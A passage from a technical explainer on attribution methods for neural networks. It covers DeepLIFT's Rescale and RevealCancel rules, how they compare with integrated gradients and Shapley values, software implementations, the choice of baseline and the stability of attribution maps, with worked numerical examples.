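Here x⁰ is the input to the nonlinearity on the baseline. The positive part gets the multiplier Δy⁺/Δx⁺ and the negative part gets Δy⁻/Δx⁻. If a neuron's two parts cancel exactly, its difference from the baseline is zero. Giving it a multiplier of zero would stop credit from reaching the features that feed into it, so the Linear rule assigns half of the neuron's weight to the positive part of the next neuron and half to the negative part.

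Shrikumar and colleagues motivate the rule with a network that computes the smaller of two numbers, min(i₁, i₂), as i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂). When the input changes from the baseline (0, 0) to (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1. The input to the ReLU falls from 0 to −2, so the ReLU's output stays at 0.

Under Rescale, the ReLU's multiplier is 0/(−2) = 0, so no contribution passes through it. The input i₁ gets 1 through its direct connection to the output, and i₂ gets 0. Integrated gradients gives the same split because i₁ is the smaller input all along the straight-line path, which makes the gradient (1, 0) throughout.

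Under RevealCancel, Δx⁺ = 1 comes from i₁ and Δx⁻ = −3 comes from i₂. The first formula gives Δy⁺ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(0 − 0) = ½, and the second gives Δy⁻ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(0 − 1) = −½. The output subtracts the ReLU term, so i₁ gets 1 − ½ = ½ and i₂ gets 0 + ½ = ½.

The argument for the even split is that raising i₁ from 0 to 1 doesn't change the output while i₂ is still 0. The argument for giving everything to i₁ is that i₂ could fall from 3 to 2 without changing the output. But the even split is also less sensitive to small changes in the inputs. At (0.99, 1), Rescale and integrated gradients give everything to i₁, and at (1.01, 1) they give everything to i₂, although the output differs by only 0.01. RevealCancel gives each input about ½ in both cases.

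RevealCancel can pass back noise that Rescale blocks. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 2), with x₁ = 3, x₂ = 2 and a baseline of zero for both inputs. The neuron outputs zero for both the baseline and the image, so Rescale passes nothing back. But x₁ alone would have made the neuron fire, so RevealCancel passes back +½ for x₁ and −½ for x₂. If the neuron detects a pattern and output zero because the pattern was absent, these two values only add noise to the attribution map.

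### The link to Shapley values

RevealCancel averages over orders to compute the Shapley value for two participants, the positive part and the negative part. For min(i₁, i₂), each part consists of one input, so the result is the exact Shapley value. With more inputs it is an approximation, because RevealCancel divides each part's credit among its inputs in proportion to their size.

DeepLIFT scores and Shapley values can differ even for a neuron with two positive inputs. Suppose y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), with an input of (2, 0.5) and a baseline of zero, so y rises from 0 to 1.5. Both DeepLIFT rules split this increase in the ratio 2 to 0.5, which gives 1.2 and 0.3. The Shapley value averages each input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. If x₁ comes first, it adds 1 and x₂ adds 0.5. If x₂ comes first, it adds nothing and x₁ adds 1.5. The averages are 1.25 for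 x₁ and 0.25 for x₂.

Shrikumar and colleagues credit Lundberg and Lee, who developed the SHAP family of explanation methods, with pointing out that DeepLIFT is a fast approximation of Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee described an early version with only the Linear and Rescale rules. Computing exact Shapley values requires running the network on a vast number of mixtures of image and baseline pixels. DeepLIFT is faster because it averages inside single neurons and never runs the network on these mixtures.

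### Two wirings of one function

Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT's answer depends on how a network computes its function. They give two networks that produce the same output for every input:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The inner expressions differ only when x₁ is below 1, and then both networks output 0. Both outputs rise from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (3, 1).

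Integrated gradients follows the points (3α, α), where the output is ReLU(2α − 1). The gradient is (0, 0) until α = ½ and (1, −1) afterwards, so the attributions are 3 · ½ = 1.5 for x₁ and 1 · (−½) = −0.5 for x₂, whichever network the program uses.

For f, the Rescale rule gives both inner ReLUs a multiplier of 1. The outer ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is ½. The attributions are 3 · ½ = 1.5 and −1 · ½ = −0.5, the same values that integrated gradients gives.

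For g, the input to the first inner ReLU rises from −1 to 2 while its output rises from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is ⅔. The outer ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1. The attributions are now 3 · ⅔ = 2 and −1. They still add up to 1, so the completeness check does not reveal the discrepancy.

| Network | Input | Integrated gradients | Rescale | RevealCancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
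| i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂) | (1, 3) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| f | (3, 1) | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| g | (3, 1) | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) | (1.5, −0.5) |

This is why DeepLIFT lacks implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a network may have more parameters than its function requires. Training could then reach either of two sets of parameter values that give the same function, depending, for instance, on the starting values. DeepLIFT would give different attributions for the two sets, even though the predictions are identical.

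RevealCancel agrees with integrated gradients on both networks, but it also depends on the wiring. A designer could add a neuron to the min network that passes i₁ − i₂ unchanged to the ReLU, and the output would stay the same for every input. But the published Linear rule sorts a neuron's contribution by the sign of its total change. At (1, 3) the new neuron's total change is −2, so its whole contribution counts as negative, the positive part is zero, and the attributions revert from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0). The added neuron doesn't affect Rescale, because Rescale only multiplies by 1 there.

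### When Rescale and integrated gradients agree

The two methods are identical within a single layer, which partly explains the numbers above. For a neuron that computes y = σ(z), where σ is a nonlinearity and z = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, the gradient for input i is wᵢσ′(z). Integrated gradients averages this gradient as the inputs move in a straight line from their baseline values to their final ones, so the attribution for input i is wᵢΔxᵢ times the average of σ′ along the line. That average is Δy/Δz, which is the Rescale multiplier.

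Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, give another proof of this equivalence. They expand the network's output into a Taylor series, a sum of products of powers of the feature differences. Terms that contain only one feature belong to that feature, and attribution methods differ in how they divide the terms that several features share. Integrated gradients divides each shared term in proportion to the exponents, so x₁ gets two thirds of a term in x₁²x₂. Rescale does the same within each layer, so Deng and colleagues describe it as a layer-wise version of integrated gradients. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) restates the result.

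Rescale and integrated gradients can differ once there are several layers, because hidden neurons usually don't change linearly when the pixels do. In g, as α goes from 0 to 1, ReLU(x₁ − 1) stays at 0 until α = ⅓ and then climbs to 2, while ReLU(x₂) rises steadily. Rescale treats both neurons as if they had risen steadily, which would have made the outer ReLU's input positive from the start, so it gives the outer ReLU a multiplier of 1. In f, both inner neurons do rise steadily, so the two methods agree.

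This also means the two methods must agree on some networks. One is a network with a single hidden layer whose output is a weighted sum of that layer. Another is a ReLU network of any depth with no biases, when the baseline is zero, because scaling the input then scales every hidden neuron in proportion. Ancona and colleagues prove that Rescale on such a network is the same as gradient times input. The gradient is also constant along the line from zero to the image, so integrated gradients gives the same numbers. This result covers the network for min, which has no biases, but not f and g, which each contain a −1.

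Real networks have biases and many layers, so how closely the methods agree has to be tested. Ancona and colleagues compared them on MNIST, CIFAR10, Inception V3 and film reviews. They removed random sets of features and measured how well the sum of the attributions predicted the change in output. They report a very high correlation between Rescale and integrated gradients, and conclude that Rescale is usually a good and faster approximation, especially for simple models. The dependence on wiring therefore seems to have changed the results little on these networks.

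The exception was an LSTM, a recurrent network whose gates multiply one activation by another. Ancona and colleagues use ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂) to illustrate the problem. At (2, 1) with a baseline of zero, the output rises from 0 to 1. The first ReLU has a multiplier of ½ and the second a multiplier of 1. If the program uses ordinary gradients for the multiplication, each factor's multiplier is the value of the other factor, which is 1 in both cases. The attributions are then 2 · ½ = 1 and 1 · 1 = 1, which add up to 2 instead of 1. Integrated gradients gives ¾ and ¼, which add up to 1.

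### The case for DeepLIFT

Shrikumar and colleagues argue for DeepLIFT on the basis of computation, accuracy and the dependencies that RevealCancel finds. DeepLIFT takes two forward passes and one backward pass, while integrated gradients with 50 steps takes 50 of each. Users can also reuse the baseline run for all images that share a baseline. The advantage grows when they average over several baselines, since integrated gradients needs a full set of steps for each.

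DeepLIFT also has no integration error, so if its attributions fail the completeness check, more computation will not correct them. The likely cause is a layer for which the software lacks a suitable rule.

Shrikumar and colleagues offer two experiments on dependencies, the first of which is the pixel-erasing test on MNIST. Their network had two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and classified 99.2% of the test digits correctly. To turn an 8 into a 3, for example, they subtracted each pixel's attribution for "3" from its attribution for "8". They erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 of the 784 pixels, and measured how far the log-odds (the difference between the two logits) moved towards "3". They repeated this for about 1,000 test images per pair of digits.

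RevealCancel shifted the log-odds more than any other backpropagation method, including integrated gradients. Using Rescale on some layers made the results worse. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative gradients at each ReLU, did poorly. Shrikumar and colleagues suspect that methods without negative values are poor at distinguishing two classes.

Erasing pixels is less artificial here than in photographs, because black is the normal background of these digits. But the test does not measure whether a gap between strokes helped the network recognise the digit, because pixels that are already black match the black baseline and so get no attribution.

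The second experiment used simulated DNA, in which the experimenters knew where the relevant patterns were. They generated sequences of 200 letters and inserted up to three copies each of two patterns, one that the protein GATA1 binds to and one that TAL1 binds to. A quarter of the sequences contained both patterns, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1 and a quarter neither. One network learned three tasks: detecting GATA1, detecting TAL1, and detecting whether both were present. The baseline gave each letter its average frequency.

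Detecting both patterns resembles the min function, since one pattern alone is not enough. On this task, gradient times input, integrated gradients and Rescale sometimes gave a clear TAL1 match a total score of zero or less, even in sequences that contained both patterns. RevealCancel never did this, but its scores formed tiers because it divided the credit for a pattern's presence among all the copies in a sequence.

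Using RevealCancel on every layer produced noisy scores. Using it on the fully connected layer and Rescale on the convolutional layers worked best. Shrikumar and colleagues think the convolutional neurons act as pattern detectors, so the contributions to an inactive neuron's input are mostly noise.

This experiment is stronger evidence than a map that merely looks right, but it shows only which patterns determined the labels, and a network can reach the correct label without giving both patterns equal weight. RevealCancel throughout worked best for the digits, while a mixture of rules worked best for the DNA. Neither experiment used photographs, so someone explaining a large image classifier has little evidence for choosing between these combinations.

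### What software calls DeepLIFT

Most current software implements only the Rescale rule because, as Ancona and colleagues showed, a program can compute it by ordinary backpropagation if it replaces the gradient of each nonlinearity with Δy/Δx. This takes a few lines of code and works for many architectures. RevealCancel does not fit easily into this scheme because it has to carry two multipliers through the network, one for the positive part and one for the negative part.

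The original library, kundajelab's *DeepLIFT*, includes both rules. Kundaje's group at Stanford developed it and tested it with versions of Keras and TensorFlow that are now several years old. As of mid-2026, the code had last changed about four years earlier, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of scientific software. For architectures that the library does not cover, kundajelab recommends DeepExplain, by Ancona and colleagues; DeepExplainer (also called DeepSHAP), from the SHAP package; or Captum, for PyTorch. None of these supports RevealCancel, but Captum will add it in a later release, according to its *DeepLift* documentation.

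All three packages therefore compute DeepLIFT maps with the Rescale rule. RevealCancel's good results on the digits and the DNA do not apply to these maps, and Rescale behaves like integrated gradients on the min function.

The name DeepLIFT is also used for methods with different numbers of baselines. DeepSHAP averages Rescale attributions over several baselines, and *Tutorial A3 Deep LIFT SHAP*, from the genomics library tangermeme, combines the two names as "DeepLIFT/SHAP". The R package innsight, described in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023), implements both rules.

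| Software | Rules | Points to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Original library | Rescale, RevealCancel | Few layer types; old versions of Keras and TensorFlow |
| DeepExplain | Rescale | Uses ordinary gradients where activations multiply; one baseline for all images |
| DeepExplainer (DeepSHAP) | Rescale | Can be slow for many images with a single baseline |
| Captum | Rescale | Supports a limited set of nonlinearities; cannot see inside PyTorch's built-in recurrent layers |
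| innsight | Rescale, RevealCancel | Uses Rescale unless the user chooses otherwise |

Max pooling layers, which are common in image classifiers, need particular care. They pass on the largest of several neighbouring activations. Suppose two neighbours have activations of (0, 2) on the baseline and (5, 1) on the image. The maximum rises from 2 to 5, a difference of 3. Ordinary backpropagation gives all the credit to the first neuron because it has the larger activation on the image. That neuron's activation rose by 5, so the attributions add up to 5 instead of 3.

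This mismatch does not arise with a uniform baseline, and kundajelab reports that it has not been a serious problem in practice. DeepExplainer preserves the total by assigning credit to the neuron that was largest on the image or the one that was largest on the baseline. Koenen and Wright let the user treat max pooling as average pooling during the backward pass. Shrikumar's experiments did not test max pooling, because the digit network used no pooling and the DNA network used average pooling.

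Layers that multiply activations, such as the gates of recurrent networks and the attention layers of transformers, are also difficult. DeepExplain uses ordinary gradients there, so its attributions probably won't add up to the change in output. DeepExplainer uses a rule based on Shapley values that preserves the total and assigns part of it to the gate. A third approach, which kundajelab credits to Poerner and colleagues, treats the gate as a fixed weight and assigns the whole attribution to the activation it controls. The same network and baseline can produce different maps that are all labelled DeepLIFT, so anyone publishing a map should state which software and rule they used.

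Captum returns the convergence delta, the gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in output, only if the user requests it. For some image tasks, kundajelab suggests computing attributions for a higher convolutional layer instead of the pixels. The map is coarser, but the backward pass goes through fewer layers.

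## Choosing the baseline

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both explain the difference between the output for the image and the output for a baseline, so the map depends on both inputs. For example, a neuron might detect an edge between a dark pixel x₁ and a bright pixel x₂ by computing ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If 0 is black and 1 is white, the image (0, 1) gives an output of 1. The table shows the attributions for three uniform baselines. The two methods give the same numbers for a single neuron.

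| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Attribution of the dark pixel x₁ | Attribution of the bright pixel x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With a black baseline, the edge appears because x₂ gets brighter, and with a white one, it appears because x₁ gets darker. Both descriptions of the neuron are correct, but a person who sees only one of the maps would name x₁ or x₂ as the cause depending on which map it is.

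Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) similarly argues that an explicit baseline can be an advantage because it makes clear which question the map is being used to answer.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the network's score at the baseline is close to zero. The attributions then add up to roughly the score for the input, so a user can read them as shares of that score without mentioning the baseline. This check is useful, but all three baselines in the table pass it and all three sets of attributions add up to 1, so a user can't choose between the baselines on either basis.

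### Pixels that match the baseline

The zeros in the table occur because both methods multiply by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Any pixel that has the same value in the image and the baseline gets an attribution of zero, however strongly the network relies on it. With a black baseline, this includes every black pixel.

Pixels close to the baseline value also get less attribution for the same average gradient. With a black baseline, a pixel of brightness 0.05 needs an average gradient 20 times that of a white pixel to get the same attribution. In a colour image, this applies to each channel separately, so a pure red pixel can get attribution only through its red value.

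*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, shows this with the classifier Inception V4. In a photograph of a killer whale, integrated gradients with a black baseline does not highlight the black parts of the animal. Changing the baseline to another colour moves the blind spot to pixels of that colour. Because of completeness, the missing credit goes to other pixels, as it does to the bright pixel in the edge example, so a viewer may conclude that the network recognises the whale without using its black skin.

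A black baseline gives black pixels zero attribution. This is reasonable if black means that a feature is missing, because a missing feature should get no credit. Sturmfels and colleagues give a medical example in which the baseline value doesn't mean absence. A model that predicts a patient's risk may have learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar is zero, which would be fatal, an all-zero baseline still gives this feature an attribution of zero.

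Black means absence in some image datasets but not in others. It does in MNIST, where the digits have a black background, and Shrikumar and colleagues chose a baseline of zeros for that reason. In a photograph, black pixels may show a shadow, a tyre or a whale.

### Other single images

One alternative is a uniform image in the average colour of the training data, which for ImageNet is a plain grey. Few objects are exactly that colour, and both lighter and darker ones can get credit, as in the last row of the table. But mid-grey pixels now get none. The average may also be a state that never occurs in real data. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* warns that this is common when there are many variables and may cause problems for a model that has seen only realistic inputs.

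Sturmfels and colleagues discuss four further choices:

- The maximum-distance baseline sets each colour value to whichever end of the range is farther away, so dark pixels become white and bright ones black. Every value then differs from its baseline by at least half the range, which removes the blind spot. But the result resembles a photographic negative, and it still contains a lot of information about the image. The map no longer compares the image with an absence of information.
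- A blurred copy of the image removes detail in a way that people readily understand as missing information. Its weakness is smooth regions. A pixel that looks like its neighbours hardly changes when the image is blurred, so it gets little credit, and the map favours edges and texture. The user also has to choose how strongly to blur.
- Uniform noise gives every pixel a random value from the valid range. This baseline has no preferred colour, but some pixels will land close to their true values by chance and get too little credit. A second random draw puts these gaps elsewhere.
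- Gaussian noise centred on the image adds random changes of a chosen size to each pixel. It produces the same chance gaps. If the noise is weak, the baseline is also still recognisable as the original, so there may be little difference in output left to explain.

A baseline that looks meaningless to a person is not necessarily neutral for the network, which may assign a high score to noise or a grey rectangle. The user should therefore record the network's output at whichever baseline they choose.

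### Averaging over many baselines

One way to avoid the blind spot is to compute a map for each of many baselines and average the maps. In the edge example, averaging the black and white rows gives 0.5 for each pixel. A black pixel can then get credit from every baseline in which that pixel isn't black.

Expected gradients, a method by Erion and colleagues, does this for integrated gradients, usually with training images as the baselines. Its attribution for feature i is the average of

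(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

over randomly drawn baselines x′ and random positions α between 0 and 1. In practice, the program draws one baseline and one position, computes one gradient, and repeats this several hundred times. The attributions add up to the output at the image minus the average output at the baselines. With training images as baselines, the map therefore shows what makes this image score higher than a typical one.

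DeepSHAP, the averaged form of DeepLIFT, needs only one backward pass for each baseline, with no positions along a line. Averaging was already an option in the original DeepLIFT paper. For DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues got sensible results both with a baseline of average letter frequencies and by averaging over shuffled versions of the sequence. Shuffling keeps the letters but destroys the patterns, so it represents absence rather well for a network that detects patterns. There is no equally obvious equivalent for photographs.

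Averaging over baselines has drawbacks. Sturmfels and colleagues found that expected gradients needs more samples than integrated gradients to come close to completeness, because it has to average over baselines as well as positions along the path. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that expected gradients also often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background. One possible reason is that if the baselines are other photographs, their backgrounds differ from the input's, so the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ in the formula is rarely small anywhere in the image.

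Averaging over baselines can also hide disagreement between their attributions. Suppose a grey pixel of brightness 0.5 enters the score with a weight of 2. Its attribution is +1 with a black baseline and −1 with a white one. The average is 0, the same attribution as a pixel that has no effect on the score.

Later variants try to choose the set of baselines more carefully. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) criticizes expected gradients for treating all baselines as equally informative, and instead evaluates each baseline and gives the better ones more weight. *FRInGe* (2026) describes another variant, Shapley Integrated Gradients, which samples a set of baselines so that the result comes closer to a Shapley value. However, weighting requires a measure of baseline quality, and attempts to compare baselines show that such a measure is hard to find.

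### Which baseline does best

Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines by removing pixels. For 1,000 correctly classified test images, they ranked the pixels using each baseline, replaced the top-ranked ones and tracked the logit of the true class. A baseline did well if the logit fell quickly. Training images and uniform noise, with attributions averaged over many draws, beat most of the other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when they replaced pixels with blurred values, but not when they used the mean.

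Any test that replaces pixels has to define what a missing pixel looks like, which is the same decision as choosing a baseline. A test that removes pixels by blurring will therefore tend to favour a map made with a blurred baseline. Sturmfels and colleagues also gave every method 500 samples, although a constant baseline needs fewer than a random one. They call their settings for blur and noise somewhat arbitrary.

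In a second test, Sturmfels and colleagues removed a box around each map's centre of mass. All the baselines did about equally well and only slightly better than a map of random noise, probably because objects tend to be in the middle of photographs, where a random map's centre of mass also falls. They end without naming a best baseline.

Picking the baseline that gives the best-looking map is unreliable, because a map can look convincing without showing what the network uses. In one experiment, researchers altered MNIST so that the brightness of the top left corner revealed the digit, then trained a network that relied heavily on that corner. Expected gradients highlighted the corner. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, outlined the digit and produced a more convincing map.

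The more recent *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* confirms that the choice matters. It tested integrated gradients with three baselines on 500 ImageNet photographs, using the classifier ResNet18. Maps were compared by their DiffID score, which is higher when adding a map's top-ranked pixels quickly raises the network's output and deleting them quickly lowers it. Integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a zero baseline, 0.272 with the mean colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy, nearly double the zero-baseline score. The paper's own method, which follows a different path from baseline to image, varied by only 0.032 across the same baselines.

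These figures measure how well the ranking of pixels predicts changes in the output, not how much the maps differ from one another. The test inserts and deletes pixels, so its results also depend on how a missing pixel is defined. Still, the gap is large enough to reverse a comparison between two attribution methods that use different baselines.

*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) cites studies of brain scans, geoscience data and ImageNet in which attributions changed with the baseline. It also cites a study by Arras and colleagues in which baselines based on the mean image or the mean of each colour channel gave better results than a zero baseline, whose results were poor and unreliable.

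Sarpong and Commey go further, calling the zero baseline almost always wrong for images and recommending a blurred or mean image instead. The DiffID scores support this for photographs, but the claim is too strong as a general rule because zero is a reasonable baseline for digits on a black background. They also say the 2020 study showed that zero and mean baselines can disagree on the sign of most attributions. Such reversals are possible, as with the grey pixel, but the study doesn't report that result, and its maps show absolute values, which hide the sign.

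### Baselines from the task

Some tasks suggest a more specific baseline. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) explains networks that detect tumours in microscope slides. A program first converts small patches of each slide into lists of numbers called embeddings, which the network takes as input. An embedding of all zeros may have an unintended meaning. The average over the dataset is skewed towards the most common class, and a random patch may come from the same class as the slide, leaving little difference to explain. The paper therefore uses patches from tumour-free slides as the baseline for slides with tumours.

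Such a map shows what distinguishes this tissue from healthy tissue, which is probably what a pathologist wants to know. This works because the task has two classes that are natural opposites. In a classifier with 1,000 classes, "goldfinch" has no single opposite, and a map that compares the goldfinch with a canary will differ from one that compares it with a fire engine.

Morasso and colleagues propose a general rule instead. They argue that an input is neutral when the network's output does not favor one class over another, so the baseline should lie on the decision boundary. Their program samples points on the boundary and selects one for each input. Their rule conflicts with the near-zero rule when a network has two classes and the user explains the probability, because the probability on the boundary is 0.5. If the user explains the logit, the two rules agree, because a probability of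 0.5 corresponds to a logit of 0.

The proposal makes the signs of attributions easier to interpret. If a feature is the volume of a brain region and the baseline lies between "healthy" and "ill", the sign could show which diagnosis an increase in volume moves the patient towards. Taking absolute values, which Morasso and colleagues describe as common practice, discards this information.

But they tested the method only on synthetic data with few dimensions. With photographs, the boundary often passes so close to the image that a tiny, deliberately chosen change can be enough to reach it. The baseline would then look just like the photograph, and the map would explain a difference nobody can see.

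### A shift that changes the map but not the prediction

A baseline's meaning can also change without anyone noticing. *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker et al., 2017) demonstrates this with two networks that make identical predictions.

The first network was trained on MNIST digits with pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). It had three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons and classified 98.3% of digits correctly. The second network was a copy of the first with only the biases in its first layer changed, so that it accepted the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel. Its inputs ran from −1 (black) to 0 (white).

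The change to the biases cancels the shift exactly. If s is the shift, w the weights of a first-layer neuron and b its bias, the new bias is b − wᵀs. The neuron then receives

wᵀ(x + s) + b − wᵀs = wᵀx + b

which is what it received before. All later activations, the outputs and the gradients are also the same. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the attribution maps should be the same too, a requirement they call input invariance.

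Plain gradients passed the test, giving the same map for both networks. Gradient times input failed because it multiplies the gradient by the shifted pixel values. Integrated gradients also failed with a baseline of zeros, but passed when the baseline was the smallest pixel value in the data.

The maps differ because zero is black for the first network and white for the second. With a baseline of zeros, the digit is compared with a black image in the first map and a white image in the second. Pixels that match the baseline get zero attribution, so the first map leaves out the black background and the second leaves out the white strokes. Using each network's smallest pixel value as the baseline gives a black image for both, since that value is 0 for the first network and −1 for the second.

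Kindermans and colleagues also constructed shifts for which the smallest-value baseline fails. They added a checkerboard pattern to every digit and adjusted the biases to cancel it. The predictions again stayed the same, but the checkerboard appeared on the integrated gradients maps with either baseline. This happens because both baselines are uniform images, whereas a blank image in the shifted data is a checkerboard.

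In the last experiment, the shift s was chosen to make gradient times input produce a hand-drawn cat, a, as the attribution map for one digit x. This requires (x + s) · g = a at each pixel, where g is the gradient, so s = a/g − x. The shift was limited to between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. The cat then appeared in the explanation of the digit, both for gradient times input and for integrated gradients with either baseline. PatternAttribution was the only attribution method that passed all these tests. It derives its reference from how the data vary, so it adjusts to the shift.

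### The reply and what it leaves standing

The obvious reply is that the baseline should shift along with the image. If x becomes x + s, a baseline x′ should become x′ + s. Write f₁ and f₂ for the two networks, so that f₂(x + s) = f₁(x) for every x. Integrated gradients for the second network is then

[(xᵢ + sᵢ) − (x′ᵢ + sᵢ)] · ∫₀¹ ∂f₂(x′ + s + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f₁(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

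which is the attribution for the first network. Kindermans and colleagues did not test DeepLIFT, but the same argument applies. Every neuron has the same activation in both networks, on the image and on the baseline, so the multiplier m(xᵢ, t) is also the same, and

m(xᵢ, t) · [(xᵢ + sᵢ) − (x′ᵢ + sᵢ)] = m(xᵢ, t) · (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

This holds for any fixed shift, including the checkerboard and the cat. It is a special case of affine scale invariance, the axiom Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add. On this view, the experiment's two results differed, as they should have, because they were answers to different questions.

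Kindermans and colleagues partly concede the point, noting that many of the methods would have passed if the data had first been normalised to undo the shift. But they regard this as a fix for one case, since other transformations would need different fixes.

The reply is mathematically correct, and it settles whether the two methods are inconsistent under such shifts, but in practice a user can still apply a different baseline from the one they intended. Image programs commonly subtract the average colour from every pixel before passing a photograph to the network. An array of zeros then represents a grey image, and a user who believes it is black will misread the map. The completeness check passes with either baseline, so it won't reveal the mistake. It is safest to define the baseline as an ordinary picture and preprocess it the same way as the photograph.

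The reply also works only if someone knows the shift. Someone given only the second network and its inputs can't tell that the checkerboard stands for a blank image. Whoever controls the preprocessing could exploit this to produce a misleading map while truthfully reporting a standard baseline of zeros. A cat on top of a digit is easy to spot, but Kindermans and colleagues point out that the same manipulation would be much harder to notice in sound or text.

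The algebra only shows how to convert a baseline from one encoding to another. It works equally well for black, grey and noise baselines, so it gives no reason to choose any of them.

### Reporting the baseline

Sarpong and Commey include the baseline in a checklist for studies that publish attributions. A study should name its baseline or, if it averages over several, state the distribution it drew them from and how many it drew. In their worked example for a photograph classifier, the entry gives the type of baseline and its setting, a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 30 pixels, and a reader would need both to reproduce the map.

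They also argue that dependence on the baseline counts as a failure only if the researcher doesn't state the baseline or presents the map as the one true explanation. Otherwise, the maps ought to differ, because changing the baseline changes the question. This is right about the method, but it sets a low standard for the researcher, who could try five baselines, publish the most attractive map and report its baseline accurately.

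A reader can judge the map better if the study also reports the network's output at the baseline, whether the baseline values apply before or after preprocessing, and a second map from a different kind of baseline. If a region stands out in both maps, the choice of baseline is less likely to be the reason. The second baseline should not miss the same pixels as the first. For example, a blurred copy of a large black object is still black in the middle, so it would give those pixels almost no attribution, just as a black image would.

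## Testing whether small changes to the image move the map

Even with the baseline, the output and the software fixed, two images that look the same to a person can have very different attribution maps. A tiny change to the inputs of the function min(i₁, i₂) moved the whole attribution from one input to the other. A stability test checks whether real networks behave the same way.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, gave the test its usual form. They call an explanation fragile if someone can alter the image so slightly that a person doesn't notice, keep the predicted label, and still get a substantially different map. In mathematical terms, the tester searches for the perturbation δ that maximises

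D(I(x), I(x + δ))

where I(x) is the attribution map of image x and D measures how much two maps differ. The search has two constraints. No pixel value may change by more than ε, and the network must predict the same label for x + δ as for x.

The limit applies to each pixel value separately. With ε = 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, no value can change by more than about 3% of the range, but all of them may change at once.

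Keeping only the predicted label fixed is a weak constraint, because the probability of "dog" could fall from 0.99 to 0.6 without changing the label. A map that explains the probability ought to change in that case, so a good test also reports how much the output changed.

### Measuring the change

Rank correlation compares the order of all the pixels in the two maps. Spearman's version is 1 if the order is the same, close to 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n pixels without ties it is

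1 − 6 · Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the number of places that pixel i moved in the ranking. If the two highest of five pixels swap places, the result is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Kendall's version counts pairs of pixels instead, subtracting the share of pairs whose order has reversed from the share whose order is the same. Both give equal weight to the top of the ranking and to the bottom, where many pixels have attributions near zero and their order means little.

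Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-ranked pixels that are still in the top k after the perturbation. It depends strongly on k. In the five-pixel example, the top-1 overlap is 0% and the top-2 overlap is 100%.

The shift of the centre of mass measures how far the highlighted area has moved. If the attributions are positive and add up to 1, the centre of mass is the average pixel position, weighted by attribution. The shift is the distance between the centres of the maps for the original and changed images.

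Maximum sensitivity is the largest change in the map that any permitted alteration to the image can cause. Researchers usually measure this change as a Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between the attributions. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that considers only nearby training images with the same predicted class. In other versions, a program alters the image itself. It can try only some of the permitted alterations, so its result is a lower bound on the true maximum.

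These measures can disagree, as a strip of ten pixels shows. At first, pixel 3 has the whole attribution of 1.

| New map | Top-1 overlap | Shift of the centre of mass | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on pixel 4 | 0 | 1 pixel | 1.41 |
| All on pixel 10 | 0 | 7 pixels | 1.41 |
| Half on pixel 1, half on pixel 5 | 0 | 0 pixels | 1.22 |

Only the shift of the centre of mass distinguishes a move to the neighbouring pixel from a move to the far end. But it misses the change in the last row, because the two halves balance around pixel 3.

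Maximum sensitivity also depends on the scale of the attributions. Doubling every logit leaves the predicted label unchanged but doubles every distance between the logit maps. A comparison between methods or networks is fair only if their maps are first put on a common scale. Ghorbani and colleagues divide each map by the sum of its attributions.

### The SqueezeNet experiment

Ghorbani and colleagues took 512 photographs from ImageNet that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, classified correctly. They explained the logit of the predicted class with the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. They ran integrated gradients with 100 steps and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule, using the average value of each colour channel as the baseline for both. They took the absolute value of each attribution, so a change from +0.3 to −0.3 counted as no change.

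They tested four kinds of perturbation:

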